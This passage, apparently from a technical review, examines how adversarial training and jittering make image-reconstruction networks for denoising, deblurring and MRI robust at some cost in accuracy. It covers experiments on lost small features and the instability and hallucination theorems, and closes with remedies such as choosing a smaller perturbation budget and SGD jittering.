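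In later U-Net experiments, Krainovic and colleagues found that jittering made networks more robust in all three tasks they tried, but matched adversarial training only for denoising.

Auras, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) illustrate the trade-off with classical methods in *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems*. They reconstructed signals of 1,024 values from 512 random measurements, and perturbed each measurement by at most 0.2. Tikhonov regularisation was very sensitive to perturbations when its strength was chosen for the best ordinary accuracy. A much stronger setting was less sensitive but smoothed the signal too much. Their version penalises differences between neighbouring values, so it is not identical to jittering, but increasing its strength has a similar effect.

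The result also depends on how one measures harm. Under attack, the squared error of total-variation minimisation rose noticeably, but the method still preserved every jump in the signal and its direction. Auras and colleagues therefore argue that squared error alone is not enough to call such classical methods non-robust. Squared error alone can also mislead for jittered networks, because a blurred edge and a missing tumour can have the same squared error.

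## How much accuracy do trained networks lose in experiments?

In experiments with deep networks, the effect of training for robustness on clean images has ranged from almost none to visible smoothing. To judge the loss, researchers need both the clean error and the worst-case error of the same network, trained with and without perturbations. They also need to look at the images, because a reconstruction can lose a detail with only a small change in average error.

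### One U-Net trained in three ways

Krainovic and colleagues compared standard training, adversarial training and jittering on three tasks. For denoising, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every colour value of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. For deconvolution (undoing a known blur), they blurred the photographs over 8 by 8 pixels and added the same noise. For MRI, they used single-coil knee scans from fastMRI and kept a random quarter of the measurements.

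| Task | Training images | Test images | Weights in the U-Net | Largest budget (share of measurement energy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 34,000 | 2,000 | 120,000 | 30% |
| Deconvolution | 34,000 | 2,000 | 120,000 | 30% |
| MRI | 31,000 | 7,000 | 480,000 | 3% |

The budgets limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. A perturbation with 30% of the energy of a typical measurement vector is 55% as long as that vector, so the largest budgets are severe. Both training and testing used projected gradient descent (PGD), so the measured robust risks are lower bounds.

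The standard network was fairly robust for denoising but less so for deconvolution and MRI. Jittering lowered the robust risk in all three tasks, but it matched adversarial training only for denoising, as the linear theory predicts.

Krainovic and colleagues report clean errors less completely, plotting them for denoising without giving the values. At similar robust risk, the jittered networks had a lower clean error than the adversarially trained ones, and the difference grew with the budget. For comparison, the formula for the best linear denoiser predicts that clean error increases by about 0.1 dB at a budget of 3% and by at most 1.5 dB at 30%.

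For deconvolution and MRI, the paper gives robust risks and example images but no clean errors. This is a serious gap because the linear theory predicts a larger loss of accuracy for an ill-conditioned operator such as a blur. Readers can't determine the clean error from the robust risk, which only sets an upper limit on it.

### The same robustness at a lower cost

Jittering and adversarial training have the same clean error in the linear denoising model. But a U-Net trained with jittering had lower clean error than one trained adversarially, even though the architecture, data and robust risk were about the same. Adversarial training therefore lost more accuracy than that level of robustness required.

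There are two plausible explanations. The robust objective does not always fully determine the output at clean measurements, as in the two-image example when the measurements lie between ε and 2ε apart, so two networks can have the same robust risk but different clean errors. Adversarial training may also be harder to optimise, because the perturbations change whenever the weights change. Krainovic and colleagues do not test either explanation. Their comparison also relies on PGD, which could have underestimated the robust risk more for the jittered networks than for the others.

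A smaller experiment on greyscale photographs, with a noise level of 0.2, also tested weight decay and Jacobian regularisation, which penalises the squared entries of the network's Jacobian. In the linear model, both methods are equivalent to jittering.

With a U-Net, Jacobian regularisation was about as robust as jittering and adversarial training, but it had a slightly higher error on clean images than jittering and took four times as long for each pass through the data. Weight decay was worse than jittering on both clean and perturbed images. The error on clean images therefore depends on the method used to make a network robust, as well as on how robust the network is.

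### Is the loss visible as blur?

In example images reconstructed with and without perturbations, the standard network was visibly sensitive to perturbations with 3% of the measurement energy for denoising, 0.3% for MRI and 0.1% for deconvolution. These perturbations are about 17%, 5% and 3% as long as a typical measurement vector.

Jittering made the networks robust, but for larger budgets it also made the images smoother than adversarial training did, most clearly in deconvolution. Krainovic and colleagues confirmed this for deconvolution by computing each reconstruction's total variation, which adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. Averaged over 2,000 test images, total variation was lower, meaning the images were smoother, with jittering than with standard or adversarial training.

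The noise levels help to explain this. The search for the best jittering level covered roughly 2 to 4 for deconvolution, or about 8 to 16 times the ordinary measurement noise, and roughly 0.2 to 0.6 for denoising. Noise as strong as that used for deconvolution hides fine texture, so the network learns to return mainly coarse structure, and it does the same when the measurements are clean.

Smoothness does not reliably measure lost accuracy, though, because total variation also falls when a network removes leftover noise or false texture. In the denoising experiment, the jittered networks gave smoother images at large budgets and still had a lower clean error than the adversarially trained ones. A smoother image can be more accurate because the conditional mean can look blurred, and a sharper image may contain detail in the wrong place.

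The linear theory also predicts lower contrast, because the robust denoiser shrinks every difference from the average image. Krainovic and colleagues did not measure contrast separately. One could test this directly by adding a detail of known brightness to an image and measuring what fraction of that brightness remains in the network's reconstruction.

### MRI networks trained to keep small features

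In medicine, the most worrying loss is a small structure that disappears. Cheng, Calivá and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, describe how networks tend to miss rare small features of the knee, such as tears in the meniscus. They point out that mean squared error and SSIM do not reflect these losses. To address this, they search for features that a network fails to reconstruct and then train it on them.

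The same group tested the idea further in *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*. The experiments used 34,742 training slices and 7,135 validation slices from the single-coil fastMRI knee data, with scans accelerated four or eight times. The networks were a U-Net and I-RIM, an iterative network that had won the single-coil fastMRI challenge.

The test added a small connected feature of 10 pixels near the centre of the image, and then removed measurements as an accelerated scan would. The search tried 11 random features for each slice and kept the one that the network reconstructed worst. A feature counted as lost if the normalised error in and around it exceeded 0.25. (The normalised error is the squared error divided by the squared length of the correct image.)

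Training used the same search, with an extra loss term that gave ten times the normal weight to the error around the feature. The network received the measurements of x + h, where h is the added feature, and had to return x + h, not x.

For comparison, the study also trained networks with extra weight on real lesions, which a radiologist had marked with boxes. The table gives the results for the three kinds of training, where "lesion error" is the average normalised error inside the boxes.

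| Scan and network | Training | Clean PSNR (dB) | Clean error, whole image | Lesion error | Added features lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×, U-Net | Standard | 31.85 | 0.0345 | 0.0521 | 88.9% |
| | Added features | 31.78 | 0.0349 | 0.0528 | 3.4% |
| | Real lesions | 31.76 | 0.0351 | 0.0544 | 88.1% |
| 4×, I-RIM | Standard | 32.45 | 0.0341 | 0.0465 | 10.6% |
| | Added features | 32.48 | 0.0338 | 0.0457 | 0.01% |
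| | Real lesions | 32.57 | 0.0331 | 0.0423 | 17.4% |
| 8×, U-Net | Standard | 29.85 | 0.0493 | 0.0923 | 93.0% |
| | Added features | 29.84 | 0.0495 | 0.0910 | 13.4% |
| | Real lesions | 29.81 | 0.0496 | 0.0885 | 93.0% |
| 8×, I-RIM | Standard | 30.95 | 0.0444 | 0.0709 | 91.0% |
| | Added features | 30.98 | 0.0439 | 0.0711 | 2.9% |
| | Real lesions | 31.07 | 0.0430 | 0.0642 | 92.8% |

Training on added features greatly reduced the number of lost features in every case. The clean error rose by about 1% for the U-Net at fourfold acceleration and fell by about 1% for I-RIM, so this kind of robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy.

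This is consistent with the averaging argument, because the correct output changed along with the measurements, so the added features created little conflict. Standard networks probably lose such features because almost no training images contain them, so the conditional mean leaves them out. Adding them to the training set makes them more probable. According to the study, its method reduces to data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) when it uses random search.

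The study also checked whether the measurements still contained the added features. In more than 99% of cases, the feature changed the remaining measurements by more than a set tolerance, which means it did not lie entirely in the kernel. But the size of this change was only weakly related to the network's error (correlation −0.14), so missing measurements alone do not explain why networks lose these features.

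### Added features are not real lesions

The benefit hardly carried over to real lesions. Training on added features reduced the lesion error by 1.7% for I-RIM at fourfold acceleration and by 1.4% for the U-Net at eightfold acceleration, but raised it slightly in the other two cases. A radiologist who compared the reconstructions saw only slight improvements.

Training on the real lesions worked better for I-RIM, whose lesion error fell by 9% at both accelerations. The improvement was statistically significant for most types of lesion, but it did not extend to the added features. These networks still lost most of those features at eightfold acceleration, and I-RIM lost more of them than before at fourfold acceleration.

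The study then used a classification network to look for abnormalities in patches of 64 by 64 pixels. It detected 78.4% of the abnormal patches in images from full scans. In eightfold accelerated scans reconstructed by the standard U-Net, it detected 60.1%. Training on added features raised this to 62.0%, and training on real lesions to 67.9%.

The share of missed patches therefore fell from 39.9% to 38.0% with added features. This relative reduction of just under 5% appears to be the 4.8% given in the study's abstract. The classifications from the standard and robust U-Nets did not differ significantly. For I-RIM, detection fell from 75.6% to 74.4%. In the U-Net experiment, accelerating the scan lowered detection by about 18 percentage points, and training on added features recovered only about two of them.

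Detection rates are an imperfect measure of image quality too. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the classifier detected 89.7% of abnormal patches in the U-Net's fourfold accelerated images, compared with 86.1% in the full scans, but it also raised more false alarms on the U-Net's images. A reconstruction can apparently make the classifier more likely to report an abnormality without showing the lesion more faithfully.

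### How a good PSNR can hide a lost lesion

PSNR averages the error over all pixels, and a lesion covers few of them. The standard U-Net's average PSNR at fourfold acceleration is 31.85 dB. For an image of 320 by 320 pixels with values between 0 and 1, this corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.00065, or a total squared error of about 67 over 102,400 pixels.

Suppose a lesion covers 10 by 10 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.1. If a network that had reconstructed the lesion perfectly now lost it completely, the squared error would rise by 100 × 0.1² = 1, and the PSNR would fall from 31.85 to 31.79 dB. An unnoticeable brightness error of 0.003 in every pixel would lower the PSNR by the same amount.

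SSIM has a similar weakness. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the lesion affects 256 of 98,596 windows. Even if the score in all 256 fell from 0.72 to zero, the average over the image would fall by only 0.002.

Both changes are about as large as those in the fourfold U-Net experiment, where training on added features reduced PSNR by 0.07 dB and SSIM by 0.002. We cannot tell from a change of this size in PSNR or SSIM whether lesions survived. The network did not necessarily lose lesions, as the error inside the lesion boxes rose by only about 1%.

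Choosing a network by PSNR or SSIM can mean picking the one that reconstructs lesions less accurately. At eightfold acceleration, the U-Net trained on real lesions had slightly lower PSNR and SSIM than the standard U-Net, but its lesion error was 4% lower.

The robust risk has the same problem because it also averages over the image. A perturbation that maximises the total squared error may produce a faint error everywhere and barely change the lesion. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (2022) therefore reports an attack aimed directly at regions where doctors had diagnosed disease. Very small changes to the k-space data substantially degraded these regions and sometimes altered features that matter for the diagnosis.

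### Is the budget larger than the real noise?

The perturbations in that attack were about as large as the thermal noise present in every MRI scan. But random noise spreads over all directions, which makes it much less harmful than a worst-case perturbation of the same length. The similar size therefore doesn't show that a training budget this large is realistic, or that it justifies the loss of accuracy.

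In a scan with 50,000 measurements, the noise along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only about 0.4% of the noise's total length. A perturbation budget equal to that total length therefore guards against perturbations that the scanner's noise would almost never produce, so giving up accuracy for it may bring little benefit in ordinary use.

A smaller budget is also risky, because errors in the assumed forward operator can be larger and more systematic than thermal noise. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* also found that very small, adversarially chosen rotations could have effects similar to those of the k-space perturbations. A Euclidean budget describes rotations poorly, because a slight rotation can change many measurements at once and also rotates the correct output.

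*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) trains linear methods and neural networks for the worst case over a set of data distributions. Its budget limits how far the distribution can shift, which may allow large changes to some measurements if the others change little. A loss of accuracy under this budget would therefore not be directly comparable to a loss under a fixed budget for each measurement.

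### Separating averaging from other causes

A higher clean error after adversarial training does not by itself show that averaging caused it. Let f_s and f_a be the networks that standard and adversarial training actually produce, m the conditional mean, and f* an ideal function with the lowest robust risk. Writing R(f, 0) for the clean error, the measured loss of accuracy is

R(f_a, 0) − R(f_s, 0) = averaging + a − s,

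where

averaging = R(f*, 0) − R(m, 0),
a = R(f_a, 0) − R(f*, 0),
s = R(f_s, 0) − R(m, 0).

The averaging term is the accuracy loss caused by the objective. The terms a and s measure how far each trained network departs from its ideal because of limited capacity, poor optimisation or too few data. Averaging and s cannot be negative, but the measured loss can be if s is large enough, as in Raj and colleagues' experiments with Gaussian measurements. Averaging can therefore be present even when an experiment measures no loss, and a large measured loss can have causes other than averaging.

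Averaging is easiest to isolate in the simulations of Krainovic and colleagues, who trained one-layer linear networks on random signals from a known subspace. The results matched the theory, with both a and s close to zero, so almost all of the accuracy loss came from the objective. For a U-Net on photographs, nobody knows f* or m, so separating the terms requires further experiments.

If larger networks trained adversarially with the same budget have lower clean error on the training images, limited capacity was part of the problem. Krainovic and colleagues used one network size for each task, so their results do not show how much capacity mattered. Their U-Net for photographs was small, with 120,000 weights.

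**Optimisation.** If a second method reaches the same robust risk with a lower clean error, adversarial training did not find the best available network. The denoising results with jittering are an example. Training failed more obviously in the MRI study. I-RIM could train on added features of 10 to 1,000 pixels, but the U-Net did not converge on them, so it was trained only on 10-pixel features. The U-Net was the smaller network, so limited capacity could also explain this.

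Comparing the clean error on training and test images would show whether a network has overfitted to too few images, and training on more images would show whether the loss shrinks. Krainovic and colleagues plot each method's training error to show when training converges, but they do not compare clean errors on training and test images. Overfitting seems unlikely in their denoising experiment, because each of the 34,000 training images supplied 49,152 colour values and the network had only 120,000 weights. Overfitting is a greater concern for rare lesions, and the MRI study suggests that I-RIM may have slightly overfitted the limited number of real abnormalities.

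The two-image example suggests a more specific test, in which the same network is trained with several budgets ε on two images whose noise-free measurements are a distance d apart. If averaging causes the loss of accuracy, the network should start to mix the images at perturbed measurements when ε reaches d/2, and at the clean measurements by the time ε reaches d. Limited capacity or poor optimisation could make these changes less sharp, but would not by themselves make the loss depend on d in this way. None of the experiments above varied the budget around a known distance between two images.

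The closest result comes from U-Net denoisers that Krainovic and colleagues trained with very large perturbation budgets ε. As the linear theory predicts, these networks began returning zero at about the point where ε² exceeds the average image energy. This happened both without noise and at two noise levels.

Limited capacity cannot easily explain the switch in the noise-free case, because copying the input is a simple task for a U-Net. The objective drove the network to discard the image. The experiment confirms the mechanism, but its perturbation budget is large enough to erase the entire picture, so it doesn't show how much accuracy networks lose through averaging at the much smaller budgets that matter in practice.

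## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

If only two images are possible, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when their measurements are within ε of each other, where ε is the maximum perturbation size, but not when they are more than 2ε apart. For real scans, whether the loss is avoidable depends on the scanner and on which images occur.

### Accuracy on similar measurements requires sensitivity

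Gottschling and colleagues proved the central result in the January 2020 version of *The troublesome kernel*. In its simplest form, it concerns two images x₁ and x₂ that lie a distance D apart, with measurements y₁ and y₂ a distance d apart. If a network f reconstructs each image with an error of at most a, its local Lipschitz constant L must satisfy

L ≥ (D − 2a)/d.

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. The path from x₁ to x₂ by way of the two reconstructions cannot be shorter than the direct distance, so

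D ≤ ‖x₁ − f(y₁)‖ + ‖f(y₁) − f(y₂)‖ + ‖f(y₂) − x₂‖ ≤ a + Ld + a.

This result does not depend on the network's architecture or training, so it also covers classical methods. Solving for a shows that, at a given level of stability, at least one of the two images must have an error of (D − Ld)/2 or more. The table applies this bound to the tumour signals, where D = 0.4 and d = 0.005566.

| Local Lipschitz constant L | Minimum error on the worse signal | As a share of the tumour |
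|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 0% |
| 36 | 0.100 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.172 | 43% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 49% |

The theorem limits how insensitive an accurate network can be, but a large L is harmful only if the real disturbances are large enough to change the output significantly. With L = 72, a disturbance of length 0.0001 changes the output by at most 0.0072, or about 2% of the tumour's size. If the scanner's errors are never much larger than 0.0001, the network can be accurate and stable enough in practice.

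The two measurements do not have to be identical, so the trade-off also arises when the kernel contains only zero. In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues analyse the trade-off for linear imaging problems that have enough measurements to determine the image. In these problems, the difficulty comes from ill-conditioning.

### Does adversarial training escape the theorem?

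According to the 2020 version, adversarial training would not cure instability, because a flexible enough network would still fit every training pair closely. The tumour signals showed that this is true only for small budgets. If ε is at least d, the training set in effect contains y₂ with two contradictory targets, x₁ and x₂. Whatever the network returns, its errors on these two pairs add up to at least D, so the theorem no longer implies that L is large. The network can become stable, but only by losing accuracy on at least one of the images. If a network trained with a budget between d/2 and d still recovers both images from clean measurements, the theorem applies and the instability remains.

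The argument in the 2020 version fits ordinary data augmentation better than adversarial training. If someone adds a fixed number of randomly perturbed copies of each measurement, two copies almost never coincide, so a flexible enough network could fit all of them and remain unstable. In adversarial training, the search moves towards the contradictory measurements because the error is largest there.

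### The "no free lunch" theorems

In a December 2023 revision of the paper, Gottschling and colleagues present several results as "no free lunch" theorems, meaning a method that performs too well in one respect must fail in another. They list the same results in the abstract of the version *SIAM Review* published in 2025.

One theorem shows that even a stable network can hallucinate. Suppose the network recovers the image x + h exactly, where the detail h barely changes the measurements. Its output for x alone is then within L‖Ah‖ of x + h, so if L‖Ah‖ is small, the network adds h to an image that does not contain it. For example, a network with L = 10 that recovers the tumour signal exactly would return the healthy signal with an error of at least 0.344, which is most of the tumour's magnitude. This minimum error would be larger for a more stable network that still recovered the tumour signal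 exactly.

An experiment on brain images illustrates the effect. A network received 20% of the Fourier coefficients and accurately recovered an image with two artificial details, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure. When the figure was absent from the image, it still appeared in the reconstruction. When the thumb was absent, it did not appear. This is consistent with the theorem, under which only details close to the kernel have to transfer in this way.

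According to another theorem, a method with small errors on a finite training set hallucinates with high probability on infinitely many larger sets of possible images. To see why, suppose that a training image contains a detail from the kernel. The same training set could have come from a population in which most people lack that detail, and the network would include it in everyone's reconstruction.

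The theorem also shows that, for these larger sets, an algorithm that has information about the set can compute a network with small errors on it. The failure therefore comes from not knowing which images occur, and changing the size of the perturbations in training would not supply that knowledge.

The revision also extends the instability theorem to "inconsistent" networks, which recover x₁ well but x₂ poorly. The size of the error on x₂ matters, because a network that returns x₁ for both measurements has an error of D on x₂, but its output does not change. If the error on x₁ is zero and the error on x₂ is b, the triangle inequality guarantees only that the two outputs differ by at least |D − b|. An inconsistent network must therefore be unstable if its error on x₂ is much smaller or much larger than D.

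According to the abstract, hallucinations and instabilities are also not rare events where they occur, standard training may encourage them, and the balance between accuracy and stability is generally difficult to optimise. These results apply to adversarially trained networks too, but they do not determine how much accuracy such a network should lose.

### When a network can keep its accuracy

Suppose that a number c greater than zero exists such that

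‖A(x − x′)‖ ≥ c‖x − x′‖

for every two images x and x′ that occur. Without noise, a function can then recover every image exactly, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/c on the clean measurements. Kirszbraun's theorem, a classical result about extending functions, allows the same constant for all other measurements. A perturbation of length ε therefore causes an error of at most ε/c.

This also limits how much adversarial training can reduce accuracy. The function just described has a robust risk of at most (ε/c)², so the lowest possible robust risk cannot be higher. Since a network's clean error never exceeds its robust risk, the ideal robust network has a clean error of at most (ε/c)². The loss of accuracy is small if c is large compared with ε.

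Some accuracy may still be lost, because some images may have measurements very close together, and averaging those images may lower the robust risk. The loss is certain to be zero only under the stricter condition that the measurements of different images are always more than 2ε apart.

Iagaru and colleagues blurred handwritten digits from MNIST and shrank them from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, then trained a network to restore the originals. No two digits had identical small versions, so every image had its own measurement. Without noise, the network restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, although the training set had contained no examples of 1, 3 or 4.

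The closest small images were between 0.2 and 0.4 apart. On this collection, a budget below 0.1 would therefore require no loss of accuracy. When Iagaru and colleagues trained the network with random noise of length 0.3 or 0.6, it began to produce false digits, with more of them at 0.6.

The overlap between digits probably does not explain all of these errors. If noise of length 0.6 were spread evenly over the 144 pixels, it would typically move the measurement by only 0.05 along the line from one digit to another, so an ideal network would seldom confuse even the closest pair. The missing training examples probably contributed. In one case, the network turned a 4 into a 9, which suggests that noise made it rely more on the digits it was trained on.

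### Sparse images and the robust null space property

A classical condition from compressed sensing, a theory of recovering images from few measurements, guarantees separation for sparse images, which have only a few nonzero values. Photographs and scans are not sparse pixel by pixel, but many are approximately sparse after a wavelet transform, which describes an image through details at different scales.

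The forward operator A has the robust null space property of order k if there are constants ρ < 1 and τ > 0 such that

‖v_S‖ ≤ (ρ/√k) · ‖v_rest‖₁ + τ‖Av‖

for every vector v and every set S of at most k positions. Here v_S contains the values of v at the positions in S, v_rest contains the others, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The inequality prevents A from shrinking a vector almost to zero if most of that vector is concentrated in a few positions.

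Now let x and x′ each have at most k/2 nonzero values. Their difference v has at most k, so we can choose S to contain them all. Then v_rest is zero and the inequality becomes

‖x − x′‖ ≤ τ‖A(x − x′)‖.

This is the separation condition with c = 1/τ. A method that always finds the sparse image behind the measurements can therefore be exact on clean data and have an error of at most τε under perturbation.

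This protection covers only sparse images. If there are fewer measurements than unknown values, the kernel always contains nonzero vectors, and the property only requires them to be spread over many positions. Two images that are not sparse can differ by such a vector and therefore have identical measurements. The inequality still holds because the term with ‖v_rest‖₁ is large enough. For approximately sparse images, the usual guarantees of compressed sensing therefore include an additional error that grows with the distance from x to the nearest sparse image.

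Gottschling and colleagues discuss this property in the 2020 version. It would not help much with their tumour signals, even if both signals were sparse. Since A shrinks the tumour to about 1.4% of its size, τ would have to be at least 72. The guarantee would then allow noise of length 0.0056 to cause an error as large as the tumour.

### How small can the error be?

The worst-case kernel size is the largest distance between two images that could have produced the same noisy measurement. As with the D/2 limit for two images, no method can have a worst-case error below half this size. If the noise can be any vector of length up to ε, this limit also applies to the error under worst-case perturbations.

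*On the existence of optimal multi-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds* (2023) constructs a method that achieves the smallest possible worst-case error, though it may return a set of images for each measurement instead of a single one. The *SIAM Review* abstract, however, states that constructing optimal reconstruction methods may be impossible for certain problems. A formula for the best method has limited practical use if it requires the full feasible set, because nobody has a complete list of the images that could correspond to a real scan.

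In *Average Kernel Sizes*, Gottschling and colleagues replace the worst case with an average that a computer can estimate. For each measurement, their algorithm collects several images that could have produced it. For squared error, the average kernel size K is the square root of the average squared distance between two different images collected for the same measurement. They prove that the lowest possible root mean squared error on the collected images lies between K/2 and K.

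For squared error in the Euclidean norm, a short calculation that they do not give makes the result exact. The average squared distance between two different images in a collection of n is 2n/(n − 1) times the variance of the collection. The best output is the average image, so the lowest possible error is

K · √((n − 1)/(2n)).

This equals K/2 when n = 2, but rises to about 0.71K for large collections.

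Their microscopy experiment confirms the formula. It involved locating a glowing particle from a noisy picture, using four set-ups with progressively more background light and a weaker signal. They used 25 measurements per set-up and collected 1,501 possible particle positions for each measurement. The table gives the errors in nanometres.

| Set-up | Half the average kernel size | Exact minimum from the formula | Error of the average position | Error of the most probable position |
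|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.864 | 2.635 | 2.634 | 3.611 |
| A2 | 2.805 | 3.966 | 3.965 | 5.089 |
| A3 | 4.452 | 6.294 | 6.296 | 9.318 |
| A4 | 8.228 | 11.632 | 11.635 | 16.923 |

The average position is about 41% less accurate than half the kernel size might suggest, but no other method could get a more accurate position from these ambiguous data. Reporting the single most probable position instead raises the error by 28% to 48%.

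The second experiment increased the resolution of satellite images fourfold. Half the average kernel size was 144.92, in the units of the image values. The error was 161.43 for bicubic interpolation, a classical way of enlarging images, and 168.72 for the simpler bilinear interpolation. It was 184.07 for a diffusion model, a network that generates detail by removing noise in steps.

The theorem guarantees this limit only if the collection of images includes altered copies of the originals, which is a strong assumption. Gottschling and colleagues made each copy by reversing the sign of the part of the image that the measurements miss, so that the original and its copy have the same measurements. They checked visually that the copies looked realistic. If real satellite images rarely contain such reversed detail, a method could exploit this and have an error below 144.92 on the original images.

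### Must a stable method hallucinate?

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* gives limits on the size of false details. Iagaru and colleagues call a method consistent if its reconstruction would produce the observed measurement to within the noise. If the reconstruction is also realistic, meaning it belongs to the set of images that can occur, it lies in the same feasible set as the correct image. The two can then differ by at most the diameter of that set, which is the largest distance between any two of its images. If the noise has length less than ε, any false details that a consistent method inserts change the measurements by at most 2ε.

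In the other direction, they prove that a method must insert false details of sizes up to half the diameter if it returns realistic images and either reacts too little to noise or is consistent and gives nearly the same output each time. They conclude that jittering does not protect a network against hallucinations.

The conclusion is limited because the theorem assumes realistic outputs. A network that returns half a tumour violates this assumption if no patient has half a tumour. Such a network avoids inventing a convincing false detail because its image is visibly wrong or blurred. Iagaru and colleagues acknowledge that training with noise may lower accuracy and that this may prevent hallucinations.

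*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* proves a related result for methods that always return the same image for the same measurement. As such a method gets closer to producing perfectly realistic images that also agree with the measurements, its Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. A robust network therefore has to give up some realism or some agreement with the measurements.

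To find out whether this matters for MRI, Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI for pairs that could be confused in an eightfold accelerated scan, and found none. Even for the slices with the closest measurements, a U-Net reproduced details that distinguished them. Adversarial training could therefore in principle fit this dataset without averaging different slices, if the budget is no larger than ordinary noise.

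But the dataset contains only a small fraction of possible brains. Iagaru and colleagues also created new images by taking a detail from one scan, keeping only the part that lies in the kernel, and blending it into another scan. Some of the new images looked realistic, including ones with added or removed blood vessels and one with a cyst. The U-Net returned almost the same reconstruction with and without these details. A larger mass did not work as well, because removing its measured part changed its appearance considerably.

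They then replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs with similar measurements and acceptable reconstructions. For the image in each pair that the U-Net reconstructed less accurately, the error was usually more than half the distance between the two images, though of the same order of magnitude. To get the error down to half the distance, the U-Net would have had to return the average of the two images, but it usually returned a ventricle that matched neither.

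These pairs suggest that a large training budget would cause averaging in MRI. To be selected, a pair's two sets of measurements needed a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 between them. If this is in decibels, as is usual, the measurements differed by at most about 3% of their length. Krainovic and colleagues used MRI budgets of up to about 17%. At that budget, an ideal robust network would have to average the two ventricles even on clean measurements, if both images occur. The comparison is rough because Krainovic and colleagues used knee scans with fourfold acceleration.

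### Is the same trade-off unavoidable for image classifiers?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved a trade-off between accuracy and robustness for a constructed classification problem. One feature matches the class with probability p, and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. Combining the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but a perturbation too small to reverse the strong feature can reverse all the weak ones. Any classifier with an error rate of at most δ on clean examples therefore has an accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) under perturbation. If p is 95% and δ is 1%, this limit is 19%.

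Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Their result, which covers four particular datasets, is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns a constructed distribution. It is still unclear whether training on a limited number of examples from such datasets can find a robust and accurate classifier, but Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments suggest that more data can help.

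## What reduces the loss of accuracy?

Averaging reduces accuracy when the perturbation budget ε is large compared with the distance between the measurements of different images, so the simplest remedy is a smaller budget. Other remedies change the loss function, make the network smoother in another way, or change what the scanner measures.

### A budget that matches the real disturbances

In Raj and colleagues' two-pixel example with r = 0.1, halving the budget ε from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the average clean error from 0.11 to 0.012. When ε is much smaller than r, the clean error is proportional to ε⁴, so halving ε divides the error by almost 16. However, a smaller budget gives less protection against larger perturbations. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the output by 0.89 with the filter trained for 0.05, by 0.67 with the filter trained for 0.1, and by 1 with the exact inverse.

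If the training measurements already contain the scanner's ordinary noise, the budget only has to cover disturbances that are missing from the training data, such as errors in the assumed forward operator. With 50,000 measurements and a noise level of σ in each, covering the noise would take a budget of about 224σ, the noise's total length, even though the noise along any one direction exceeds 4σ only about once in 16,000 scans.

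Suppose the measurements of two images are 10σ apart. A budget of 4σ does not require averaging the images, because their perturbation sets do not touch. With a budget of 224σ, averaging is necessary even at the clean measurements. Researchers could estimate a realistic budget by scanning a test object of known shape several times. The differences between scans would show the noise and drift, and the difference between the average scan and Ax would show the error in the forward operator.

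### A separate weight on clean error

Adversarial training can also minimise the clean error plus λ times the error under perturbation. This adds one forward and backward pass to each update, which is little computation compared with a search for the perturbation that takes ten or more steps.

In Raj and colleagues' linear theorem, the weight λ and the budget ε affect the filter only through the quantity λε²/(1 + λ). Reducing λ from 1 to 1/7 therefore has the same effect as halving ε with λ kept at 1. For a network that can represent any function, the two changes are not interchangeable, because only the smaller budget can remove a conflict between targets.

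In the two-image example, the images are equally likely and their measurements are a distance d apart. If d is between ε and 2ε, the min-max objective alone does not determine whether the correct image is reconstructed from a clean measurement. Adding clean error to the objective with any positive weight makes the correct image the optimal choice.

If d is at most ε, a network whose clean outputs are a distance a from the correct images has a robust risk of at least (D − a)², by the same argument as for jittering. The loss to minimise is

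a² + λ(D − a)²,

which gives a = λD/(1 + λ) for λ up to 1. For larger λ, the best output remains the average, with a = D/2.

| Weight λ on perturbed error | Clean error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.25 D² | 0.25 D² |
| 0.5 | 0.11 D² | 0.44 D² |
| 0.25 | 0.04 D² | 0.64 D² |
| 0.1 | 0.008 D² | 0.83 D² |

Changing the weight λ moves the network along the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but does not improve the trade-off. At λ = 0.1, the network is almost perfectly accurate on clean data, but only because it has lost most of the robustness.

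### SGD jittering

Ordinary jittering adds noise to the measurements. Guan and Davenport (2024), in *SGD Jittering*, which appeared at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, add it inside the reconstruction instead. Their method applies to unrolled networks, which compute the image in a fixed number of steps:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η( Aᵀ(Axₖ − y) + v(xₖ) + wₖ ).

The first term in the brackets moves the image closer to matching the measurements, and v is a neural network that learns to correct it. The step size is η. The random noise wₖ averages to zero, is drawn anew at each step, and is added only during training. The name comes from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which also follows noisy gradients.

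The argument for SGD jittering starts with the case where the forward operator A has an exact inverse. Adding a perturbation e to the measurements y then changes the exact solution by A⁻¹e. Adversarial training and ordinary jittering both teach the network to ignore this change, even though a real change in the image could have produced the same measurements. SGD jittering doesn't perturb y, so the measurements still match the target image. Some averaging is still possible, because v receives only the noisy xₖ, and noise can make the intermediate images of two different patients overlap.

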